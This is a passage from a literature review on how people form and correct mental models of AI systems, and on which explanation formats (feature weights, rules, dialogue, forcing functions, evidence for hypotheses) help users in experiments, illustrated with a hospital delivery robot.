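2. **Find the false belief.** The nurse could have made the same wrong prediction by assuming that the porter had updated the robot's map. Asking how the robot knows that the corridor is blocked would distinguish the two mistakes.
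3. **Replace it.** The technician tells the nurse that the robot does not look into the corridor every time, and that it remembers a blockage for an hour.
4. **Test the new prediction.** The technician asks which way the robot will come at a quarter to three, and which way at a quarter past, if nobody touches the screen and the corridor stays clear. A nurse who has learned only that the robot fails to notice when a bed has gone will get the second answer wrong.

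Adding information without the second and third steps often fails. The robot could display the length of both corridors and the time of its last scan, and the nurse could still believe there is a second bed. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) summarises research on why this happens. People cannot simply erase what they have learned, so the old belief remains in memory alongside the new information. They revise it more successfully when they have the old belief and a plausible alternative in mind at the same time. "Refutation texts" therefore state the misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. They can change people's minds more effectively than the correct account alone. Telling people only that they are wrong works less well than also giving them the explanation.

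The contradictory beliefs that Keil describes suggest another reason. Someone whose knowledge is fragmented can accept a new fact without noticing that it conflicts with an old belief. The mathematics of model reconciliation omits this possibility because it treats a correction as replacing an entry in the human's model.

### What people learn about AI systems

Todd Kulesza and colleagues did some of the early experiments on mental models of AI, using music recommenders. In a 2012 study, they had 62 people spend several days teaching a recommender their tastes. Some first received extra instruction in how it made recommendations. People could quickly build sound mental models of it, and those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get it to work to their satisfaction.

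A smaller study in 2013, with 17 people, varied how sound and how complete the explanations were. An explanation was sound if everything in it was true of the recommender, and complete if it covered everything that affected the recommendations. For the robot, "it always takes the shortest free route" would be unsound if the robot also avoided crowds. "It avoids blocked corridors" would be sound but incomplete. Completeness improved participants' mental models more than soundness did. When soundness was very low, participants found the task more demanding and lost trust in the explanations. The apparently conflicting evidence that people want only one or two causes comes mostly from studies of single events, whereas Kulesza's participants needed to control a system over many recommendations. The sample was also too small to settle how much detail is best.

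Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether people learn where a system errs. In a 2019 experiment, online workers inspected objects of different shapes, colours and sizes with advice from a simulated AI system. For each object, they could accept the advice or spend time working out the answer themselves, and accepting wrong advice cost them money. The system's errors depended on the object's features, and participants had to discover the pattern from feedback. They did better when a simple rule described the errors, and when the system erred every time the rule applied rather than only sometimes.

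Bansal and colleagues give a formal version of this kind of model in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). It is a function

m: x → {T, F},

which assigns T to an input x if the person trusts the system to get it right, and F otherwise. Someone could have a perfect model in this sense without any idea of how the system works. Such a model is enough to decide when to rely on a system, but probably not to predict what happens after a change.

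An update to a machine can make a user's mental model of it wrong. Suppose the robot's estimates of its arrival time are right on 80 trips out of 100 and wrong on the 20 at lunchtime. The nurse learns to ignore the lunchtime estimates, so the errors don't mislead anyone. An update then reduces the errors to 10, all of them in the morning. The robot is more accurate, but the nurse now trusts 10 wrong estimates and ignores 20 correct ones. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 0.875. An update that removed half of the lunchtime errors and added no others would be equally accurate and have a compatibility of 1.

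Knowing where a system fails can also help people avoid the failure. In a study described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people worked with an AI system that controlled soldiers in a combat game. The researchers had planted faults in the system. One fault made the soldiers stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could draw the enemy out of that area. Those with better mental models tended to work better with the AI, though people who are good at the game may also be better at spotting the AI's faults.

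### When an explanation creates the false belief

People can also form false beliefs by trying to learn more from an explanation than it contains. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. Feature importance gave a number for how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual gave the smallest changes that would have produced a better score. A set of curves showed how the score would change as one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

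The participants answered four questions about each explanation, although no explanation contained the answers to all four. They mostly read the displayed information correctly, but when an answer was missing, they rarely noticed and made an assumption that let them produce one. Seven of the nine thought that the facts in the counterfactual must have been the most important for the original score. All nine ranked the facts by the shape of the curves. Four assumed that a fact's number in the first explanation showed whether to increase or decrease that fact. But, for example, a low score for someone's number of loans does not show whether more loans would help.

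Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on details they don't show. The participants then saw all three explanations together, which gave them enough information to answer every question. Many kept using the one they liked best and either treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. After reading about feature importance, one participant still thought that the changes in a counterfactual showed which features were important.

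The researchers therefore built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator. It identifies the user's question, checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it, says why if it can't, and then provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation and a short note about it. A second group could also use a version of the chatbot that described the explanation's limits but offered no other explanation. The third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

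| Correct "cannot tell" answers | Explanation only | Limits described | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the chatbot did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. With feature importance, accuracy on those questions was 67.6 per cent for the explanation alone and 80.4 per cent with the full Navigator. If people had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often whatever the question, they would have done worse on these questions.

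This is good evidence that the Navigator helps people recognise what an explanation leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the Navigator repairs false beliefs, since the researchers did not check what the online participants believed before using it. It may have prevented many of the misreadings rather than repaired them. The online study also had no group that received extra explanations without hearing about the limits, so the finding that extra explanations are not enough rests on the nine interviews. The Navigator also lacks the technician's last step, which is to ask for a new prediction to check that the user has understood.

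### Measuring what is in someone's head

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do. Each method can mislead them in a different way.

| Method | What the researcher might ask the nurse | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task | Which corridor will the robot take next? | A wrong theory can give the right answer. |
| Diagram | Can you draw how it chooses a route? | Some knowledge, such as timing, is hard to draw. |
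| Think-aloud | What are you thinking as you work with it? | People mention only what is on their mind. |
| Interview | How does it know that the corridor is blocked? | People may invent an answer to the question. |

A nurse who believes that the robot prefers the long corridor on Fridays might predict every Friday trip correctly if beds always arrive on that day. The technician who wrote the route planner could draw it perfectly but predict the robot's trips badly without knowing where the beds are. Predicting and drawing are both valid measures, but they test different abilities. Similarly, in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, one kind of explanation helped people estimate prices but not predict the model's output.

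If mental models are mostly fragments, the interview has a deeper problem, because the nurse may have had no theory of how the robot detects obstacles until someone asked. Performance is also an indirect measure, since a careful person can do well with a poor model by checking everything. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues used performance to indicate how accurate people's models were, and proposes inferring models from how people play a game.

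Téo Sanchez, Oleksandra Vereschak and Ophelia Deroy reviewed 88 studies of people's models of AI in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Some methods assume that people's models describe how a system behaves, and others how it works inside. The reviewers also found models based on analogies and models that treat the system as a person. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of mental models. This makes results hard to compare, and two studies that disagree about whether users understand a system may have measured different things. Giving the same people a prediction task and an interview would at least show where their answers differ between the two.

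### Systems that change and act for their users

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, argues that recent AI systems make mental models harder to form and to study. The systems are opaque, they adapt, and they increasingly act on a user's behalf across files, applications and the web, so a false belief about them can do harm before anyone notices it. For example, programmers list files in .gitignore to keep them out of a project's shared history. A user who wrongly thinks that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may send passwords to another company.

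Part of the difficulty is that users can see so little of what a machine does. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) argues that a user's model of an agent that works across email, files and calendars is bound to be incomplete, which makes surprise and regret more likely. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 62.6 per cent of software practitioners doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what sub-agents, which handle parts of a task for another agent, were doing.

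Users of coding agents also need to understand what the agent has made. An online experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that agents helped people complete their first task correctly but harmed their understanding of the resulting code. People still preferred working with the agents. If the illusion of explanatory depth applies here, they may have overestimated how well they understood the code. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could get worse as answers become easier to obtain, because people may mistake what an AI system can tell them for what they know themselves.

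People can also misunderstand a machine by borrowing their mental model of something else, such as a human colleague. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), developers see coding agents as both tools and partners. They are more likely to see an agent as a partner when they think it knows more than they do, which is also when they are least able to catch its mistakes. But they know that agents, unlike even junior colleagues, are poor at learning on the job.

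A user may never finish repairing their mental model of a system that keeps changing. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. Typically, the students noticed a risk after a failure such as an invented fact, adopted a precaution such as checking the output, and found a reason to accept the remaining risk. The next failure restarted the cycle, and their mental model of the system developed along the way. Viana and colleagues argue that people eventually settled into stable habits with televisions and early home computers, but cannot do so with language models because the models keep being updated. The interviews took place in 2025 and mostly concerned chatbots, whose mistakes at least appear on the screen.

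Learning about an agent by waiting for it to fail is riskier when the agent can delete files. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) offers a safer method by replaying part of a user's own recorded session with different coding agents and a simulated user. Sixteen people predicted how they would rank three agents and then read the replays. Fourteen ranked the agents differently from their prediction, and ten changed their first choice. The rankings show that experienced users can be wrong about which agent suits their own work, but not whether anyone understood why one agent did better. The replays were also at most three turns long, and an update to any of the three agents could make the new ranking wrong.

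## How do people explain complex systems to one another in practice?

The technician in the last example corrected the nurse's false belief by following an orderly plan. Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller wanted to know what explainers do when no researcher has set the task. Their earlier survey of experiments, *Explaining explanation, part 2* (2017), had found that people reason about causes in many ways and for many purposes. They then examined cases in which one person had explained something to another.

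### Seventy-three cases of explaining

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) analysed 73 cases from existing records, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies. They derived two models from these cases, one of local explaining, which deals with a device's surprising behaviour, and one of global explaining. They argue that, besides making a statement, an explainer has to consider what the learner knows and find out whether the learner is satisfied.

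At the ward desk, local explaining would start from the nurse's surprise at the robot's detour. The technician would need to know what route the nurse had expected, explain why the robot took a different one, and check that the explanation satisfied the nurse. If a new nurse asked how the robot finds its way around, the technician would have no surprise to start from and would first have to find out what this nurse already knew about robots and maps.

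In practice, people mix explanations of a whole system with explanations of single actions. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* that people who explain how a complex system works typically add examples, and that an explanation of one action also gives hints about the whole system. For example, "It went round because it remembers a blockage for an hour" explains this afternoon's trip, but the nurse also learns a general rule from it.

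The cases led the researchers to reject several common beliefs about explaining. The main one is what they call the "spoon feeding" model, which the DARPA research programme used early on to decide what to measure. In this model, the system generates an explanation and gives it to the user, the user understands it, and performance improves. It leaves out the user's own effort to make sense of the system. In this and later work, the group also disputes the beliefs that:

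- an explanation is a text or picture, whoever reads it;
- a system should display explanations all the time;
- explaining is over once the system has delivered a good explanation;
- "why did it do that?" and "how does it work?" call for separate explanations.

Lamia Alam's experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis system give some support to the objection to displaying explanations all the time. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. The experiments also suggest that the distinction between local and global explanation still matters. Justifying single decisions made users more satisfied at the time, whereas explaining the system in general affected how well they thought they understood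 it by the end. These results come from users' ratings rather than tests of what they understood.

Records of real explanations can reveal steps that a laboratory task would leave out, such as finding out what puzzles the listener. But they can't show which step produces understanding. If explainers who check whether their listeners understand succeed more often, that may be because they also know the system better or have more time. People may also be more likely to record an explanation that went unusually well or badly.

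### Working it out for oneself

The group's most distinctive claim is that people gain much of their understanding through self-explanation, by working out for themselves how the system behaves. The explainer's job is then mostly to supply material for this, such as failures, comparisons and boundary cases (cases close to the point where the system's behaviour changes).

Instead of telling the nurse that the robot remembers a blockage for an hour, the technician could lay out three trips from one afternoon:

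| Time | Short corridor | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Bed in the way | Long |
| 2:30 | Clear | Long |
| 3:05 | Clear | Short |

The second trip shows that the robot doesn't check the corridor every time. The corridor was clear on both the second and third trips, so something else must have changed between them, and the nurse might guess that the robot had forgotten the bed. Mueller and colleagues compare this kind of contrast to a scientific experiment. If only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing caused the change. They warn that examples chosen at random may not help.

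Even after these three trips, the nurse could wrongly conclude that the robot always prefers the short corridor after three o'clock. Ruling that out would take a fourth trip, with a bed in the way at four and a detour at half past. The technician therefore still has to find out what the nurse has concluded.

Mueller (2020), in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of learning that could be happening here. People can adjust a mental model intuitively as they get feedback, as the nurse might slowly learn how late the robot tends to be. They can also deliberately build or rearrange the model and test hypotheses about it, and the table of trips is meant to prompt this kind of learning.

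Much of the evidence for self-explanation comes from education. In a 1989 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, students thought aloud as they studied worked examples of physics problems. Those who later solved problems well had explained the examples to themselves far more than those who solved them badly. Good students might simply do more of everything, so stronger evidence comes from a later experiment in which Chi and colleagues prompted some eighth-graders to explain each line of a passage about blood circulation. These students learned more than others who read the passage twice.

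Self-explanation does not always help people learn. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Abbey Loehr reviewed the research in 2017 and concluded that it suits subjects governed by general principles. A prompt to explain one thing can draw attention away from another, explaining one's own choices can reduce learning, and other ways of teaching sometimes work better. Self-explanation therefore seems better suited to a route planner with a few firm rules than to a neural network that mistakes some shadows for beds for no reason anyone can state. With the neural network, the nurse could work hard to find a principle that isn't there.

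### The Explanation Scorecard

If users have to explain a machine to themselves, developers need a way to judge how much the machine helps them. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) proposed a scale for this in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, and Hoffman and colleagues refined it into the seven levels of the Explanation Scorecard.

| Level | What the user gets | What the robot might offer |
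|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | A camera image with the "bed" outlined |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Trips on which it correctly detected a bed |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Trips on which it took a shadow for a bed |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | The rule that it avoids a blocked corridor for an hour |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | A note that low sun makes shadows look solid to its camera |
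| 6. Exploration | A way to see what would change the result | A map from which the nurse can remove the bed to see the new route |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system, which then improves its explanations too | A button that marks the "bed" as a shadow, so that the robot learns from the mistake |

A system scores at the level of its most advanced feature, even if it skips some lower levels. The scale is ordinal, so an explanation at level 6 is not twice as good as one at level 3.

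To try it out, Hoffman and colleagues started with 165 papers on explainable AI and kept the 33 that showed real examples of machine-generated explanations. Of the 34 systems these papers described, nine scored at level 1, three at level 2, two at level 3, six at level 4, none at level 5, twelve at level 6 and two at level 7. That puts 14 systems at the top two levels, although the paper's conclusion counts only 11. One of the level 1 systems recognised faces and highlighted the regions it had relied on, but the researchers could not see why a person's nostrils or the corner of one eye should matter.

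They take the results as a sign of progress, since five of the 11 systems in an early phase of the DARPA programme had offered nothing above level 1. I would put less weight on the high scores, because a system reaches level 6 if it generates counterfactuals, even if the user can't ask for any. One system at this level told loan applicants what income would have got them the loan. This kind of explanation is useful to applicants but gives them little room to explore, and it still scores higher than one that diagnoses the system's failures.

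The ratings were also hard to make. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, and the group reached full agreement after three rounds of discussing the cases and changing the definitions. Some scores still seem inconsistent. Two image systems both let users mark which retrieved pictures were wrong, and the raters described both as letting the user train the AI, but they gave one a 6 and the other a 7. Having new raters score new systems would better test the final definitions.

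The ratings don't show that higher levels help anyone. Hoffman and colleagues leave this question to later experiments, which might compare users' mental models, trust and satisfaction across the levels. Only 11 of the 165 papers they started with discussed the methods and results of experiments with people.

### What professionals asked for

The Scorecard assumes that users want to make sense of the system. For *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues studied what people in different jobs wanted by interviewing 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included lawyers, intelligence analysts, system evaluators and leaders of development teams. All were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers asked participants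 how AI systems had been explained to them, what they felt they needed to know, and when more knowledge would have helped.

Only about half of the 18 interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had been getting, although the interviewers had expected everyone to want more and better explanations. Four said that they or people in other roles did not care or did not need to know how a system worked, but 11 said that they or others sometimes needed to examine the technical details. Five complained that the available explanations were too superficial or too detailed.

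"About half" is a rough figure. The participants answered open questions, so someone who did not mention wanting explanations may still have wanted them. Many also spoke more often about other people's needs than their own. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, and the consent form had already told them that people sometimes call AI systems "black boxes". The nurse, who has no engineer colleagues and no training in computing, might answer quite differently.

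When an explanation was poor, participants experimented. One analyst, who had to brief commanders, would "poke around" in a tool by changing one input at a time, and sometimes repeated the analysis by hand to compare the answers. If the tool still made no sense, the analyst did not use it. Others wanted to see more edge cases, or to know what data the system was trained on and whether those data fit their situation. They asked about data more often than about how the AI worked internally.

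Participants also turned to other people: they sat beside developers and asked what one participant called "dumb questions", consulted professional contacts, or watched a stranger explain the topic on YouTube. This fits Keil's argument that people manage with patchy knowledge because they know whom to ask. The technician's phone number, for example, might help the nurse more than a better screen would. Research that concentrates on what the machine should display can easily overlook this reliance on other people.

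The researchers collected these wishes in a "Playbook" for developers, arranged by role. Trainers, for example, want many edge cases and enough understanding to explain the system to others. Lawyers want an analysis of its biases and assumptions. End-users want to explore the system's behaviour and contact trusted developers, but according to the Playbook, they sometimes don't need to know how it works. The Playbook also lists needs that several roles share, since most participants had held more than one role and people in different jobs often wanted the same explanation.

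A developer could use the Playbook as a checklist of things to ask about. It is less useful as a specification because it records what a small group of experienced people thought would help them, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people can be poor judges of what they don't understand.

### Teaching a system's weaknesses

Much of what the participants wanted could go into a tutorial. Mueller and Klein had proposed "cognitive tutorials" for intelligent software in 2011, and built one for a program that analyses causes. Such a tutorial describes the system's data and methods, and includes developers' accounts of what happened when the system was pushed to its limits and users' notes on what they did when it went wrong. Its exercises are meant to let learners experience the system's limits before they matter. Learners might choose between two solutions or look for an error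 hidden in a scenario.

A tutorial for a delivery robot might show a nurse a bed, a shadow and a closed fire door, and ask which would make the robot take a longer route. The nurse would learn how the robot responds to shadows in ten minutes, instead of finding out from a late delivery.

In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) tested a tutorial of this kind in five studies. Learners read "rule cards", each giving a rule about how the system tends to behave, the reasoning behind it, examples, the conditions that change the result and how often the rule holds. They then practised with feedback and took a test on predicting what the system would do. The first four studies used a program that classifies handwritten digits, with cards on pairs such as 4 and 9. The fifth used Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. Linja collected problems drivers had reported on social media and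 wrote cards about the car's behaviour in lanes and its timid approaches.

In the last study, participants predicted the car's actions better when they had trained with the cards. The test measured prediction rather than satisfaction, and the car is a more realistic system than the digit classifier. The result supports the advice to teach people where a system goes wrong.

This evidence gives less support to the claim about self-explanation. The cards told people the rules outright, which is closer to giving them the explanation than to leaving them to compare cases, and the practice came with immediate feedback. The rules, the examples or the practice could each account for much of the improvement.

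An experiment on nutrition by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of the learner's own effort. Some people saw an AI system's recommendation, some saw the recommendation with an explanation, and some saw only the explanation, so they had to reach their own conclusion. The last group made better decisions and learned more. However, they learned about food, and someone can get better at judging meals without knowing any more about when the AI system will be wrong.

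## Which formats of AI explanation do the theories favour, and do those formats work?

In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, people learned more from an explanation when it came without a recommendation. Designers can choose from many other formats, and the theories of human explanation favour different ones.

Two of the most common formats are feature weights and rules. A feature weight is a number for how far an input pushes the decision. Suppose the delivery robot adds 4 points if something is blocking the short corridor and 1 point during visiting hours, subtracts 2 if the delivery is urgent, and takes the long corridor if the total is above zero. Rules state the conditions for a decision. Here, the robot takes the long corridor if the short one is blocked, or if it is visiting hours and the delivery is not urgent. Both accounts describe the same behaviour, but the weights make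 it easier to see how much each factor matters, while the rules show more clearly what would change the route.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a common way of displaying weights, highlighting the words that most influenced a text classifier. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared weights with rules directly. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer format that gives people the evidence for and against several answers and lets them choose.

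| Format | Theory that favours it | What the theory predicts | What trials found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Explanation selection | People can judge a decision from a few important factors. | Bansal and colleagues found no gain in accuracy over a confidence score. Lai and colleagues reduced over-reliance by favouring words that users considered relevant. |
| Rules | Mental models | People who know the conditions can predict the system. | Rawshan and colleagues found that rules helped while people could see them, but were hard to remember. |
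| Examples | Self-explanation | People work out a system's limits by comparing well-chosen cases. | Linja's training improved prediction, but it combined examples with rules and practice. |
| Counterfactuals | Contrastive explanation | People understand a decision better when they see what would have changed it. | Röber and colleagues found better price estimates with ranges, but no better predictions of the model. |
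| Stated reasons | Malle's theory of behaviour explanation | People find goals and beliefs easier to understand than mechanisms. | Gyevnar and colleagues found that people preferred explanations that seemed to mention goals. They did not test prediction. |
| Dialogue | Grounding and joint construction | People understand more if the explainer checks and adapts. | Fichtel and colleagues found better understanding only in some cases. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot helped people notice what an explanation left out. |
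| Evidence for and against several options | Data-frame theory | People are less likely to fixate on one answer. | Le and colleagues found that people agreed with a model less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. |

A format can resemble human explanation and still do little for the user. A written rationale is close to what a colleague would offer, but Mueller and colleagues report that Lamia Alam found rationales did not make users of a simulated diagnosis system more satisfied.

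### Four outcomes

A study that calls an explanation effective may mean any of four things:

- **Satisfaction.** The user likes the explanation, or feels that it helped.
- **Prediction.** The user can tell what the system will do.
- **Appropriate reliance.** The user follows the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.
- **Joint performance.** The user and the system together make better decisions.

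A nurse could find the robot's messages reassuring and predict its route correctly, but still plan a patient's treatment around the wrong arrival time. Mueller and colleagues add that an explanation should increase trust only when the system deserves it.

Many studies measure only what people report. A questionnaire can show that people trust a system more, but not whether that trust is justified. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, selected 90 studies from 1,305. Sixty measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

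People's ratings of their own understanding are also weak evidence that they understand, because people tend to overestimate how well they know how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth). In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had language models write explanations of the charts that XAI tools produce. With these explanations, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales, but they may not have understood the charts any better.

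### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several studies had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the system alone was much more accurate than people alone, and also more accurate than people using the system. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the system 75 per cent, and the system alone 87 per cent. In such studies, an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the system.

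To rule this out, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short written argument. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group passed the checks and finished.

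On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence score on any of the three tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. The overall figures combine these two effects. The book reviews were a partial exception, because when the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer were more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people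 may have learned to rely on it less.

People still liked the explanations. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of those who saw one type of expert-written explanation called the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, and accuracy rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two direct comparisons. The explanations did not make people measurably less willing to override wrong advice, which is the harm Bansal and colleagues found. The gain is small and uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from no change in the odds to a rise of 33 per cent.

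Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, note that explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others. They suggest that explanations may work better when a task is difficult or well rewarded, because checking the explanation is then worth the effort.

### Making people think first

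If people accept explanations without checking them, a better explanation may not help much. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and seldom evaluate each explanation. The mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, which are interventions, such as checklists, that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think.

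For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another.

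| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance when people chose an ingredient, but did not make them more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with forcing functions found the ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the explanation at once. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so this small loss cancelled out most of the gain on the rest. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did far worse than people with no AI.

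In this study, the more people trusted and liked the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of fully correct answers in this group from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant increase.

Later work casts doubt on forcing functions as a general solution. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which delaying the AI's advice, or asking for a provisional decision first, made people less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was accurate. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some researchers have found that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it. The paper also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison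 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

### Rules or weights

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights gave conflicting results, and Rawshan and colleagues wanted to know why. They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. They then explained each network with a simpler model that imitated it, either a set of weights or a decision tree (a branching set of rules). The simpler model agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases they used.

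The 340 participants saw rules, weights or a mixture of the two. In the first 40 trials, they predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. In the next 40, they had to change one property of the wine or mushroom so that the network would give the other answer.

Rules helped people predict the network, but only while the rules were in view. People who could see them were right 78.7 per cent of the time on mushrooms and 74.8 per cent on wine. From memory, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time on both, where guessing would give 50. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. For mushrooms, this may be partly because the weights had not helped much even when visible (65.6 per cent).

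Neither rules nor weights were better overall. People did better with rules on the mushroom data when they could see the explanation, and better with weights on the wine data when they could not. The mushroom data had more complicated patterns, which a sum of weights describes poorly. People were worse at changing the network's answer than at predicting it. On the wine data, they succeeded in changing it 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules.

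To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the user. They had first asked 24 students to think aloud, and found seven strategies. For example, some multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, while others just looked at how high each value was and whether its weight was positive or negative. In the model, a simulated user remembers a weight or rule better after using it often and recently. The user chooses the strategy with the highest value:

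value = probability of success − γ × time taken,

where γ is how much the user minds spending time. If each second costs more than one percentage point, a strategy that is right 73 per cent of the time in 9 seconds is better than one that is right 75 per cent of the time in 11.

The model's average accuracy was typically within about 2 percentage points of people's on the prediction task and within about 5.5 on the harder task. The researchers had tuned the model to each participant's answers, so this close match does not show that it could forecast how new people would behave. The model does suggest why people did poorly with rules on the harder task. It estimated that people given rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of those trials, a strategy that was fast but usually the least accurate.

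The study also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who could already read the explanations. On this evidence, a nurse could use a robot's rules if they were taped to its side, but would struggle to apply them from memory.

### Weighing hypotheses

Weights and rules both explain an answer the system has already reached. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls the usual approach "recommend and defend".

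In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposes that AI tools leave out the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI tools behave like Bluster, and Miller wants more to behave like Prudence. For instance, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three, then list the evidence for and against whichever one the doctor selects.

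Miller is now less enthusiastic about contrastive explanation than he once was. He considers it a form of persuasion because it leaves out the case for the alternative.

The proposal rests on two accounts of how people reason. In the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abduction, someone notices a surprising fact, thinks of possible causes, and judges each against the evidence. In the data-frame theory, skilled people use intuition to find a few likely frames and then test them. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who made the best decisions quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A nurse who suspects that a bed is in the way could use a tool of this kind to find evidence that does not fit that suspicion.

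Le and colleagues built such a tool around a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

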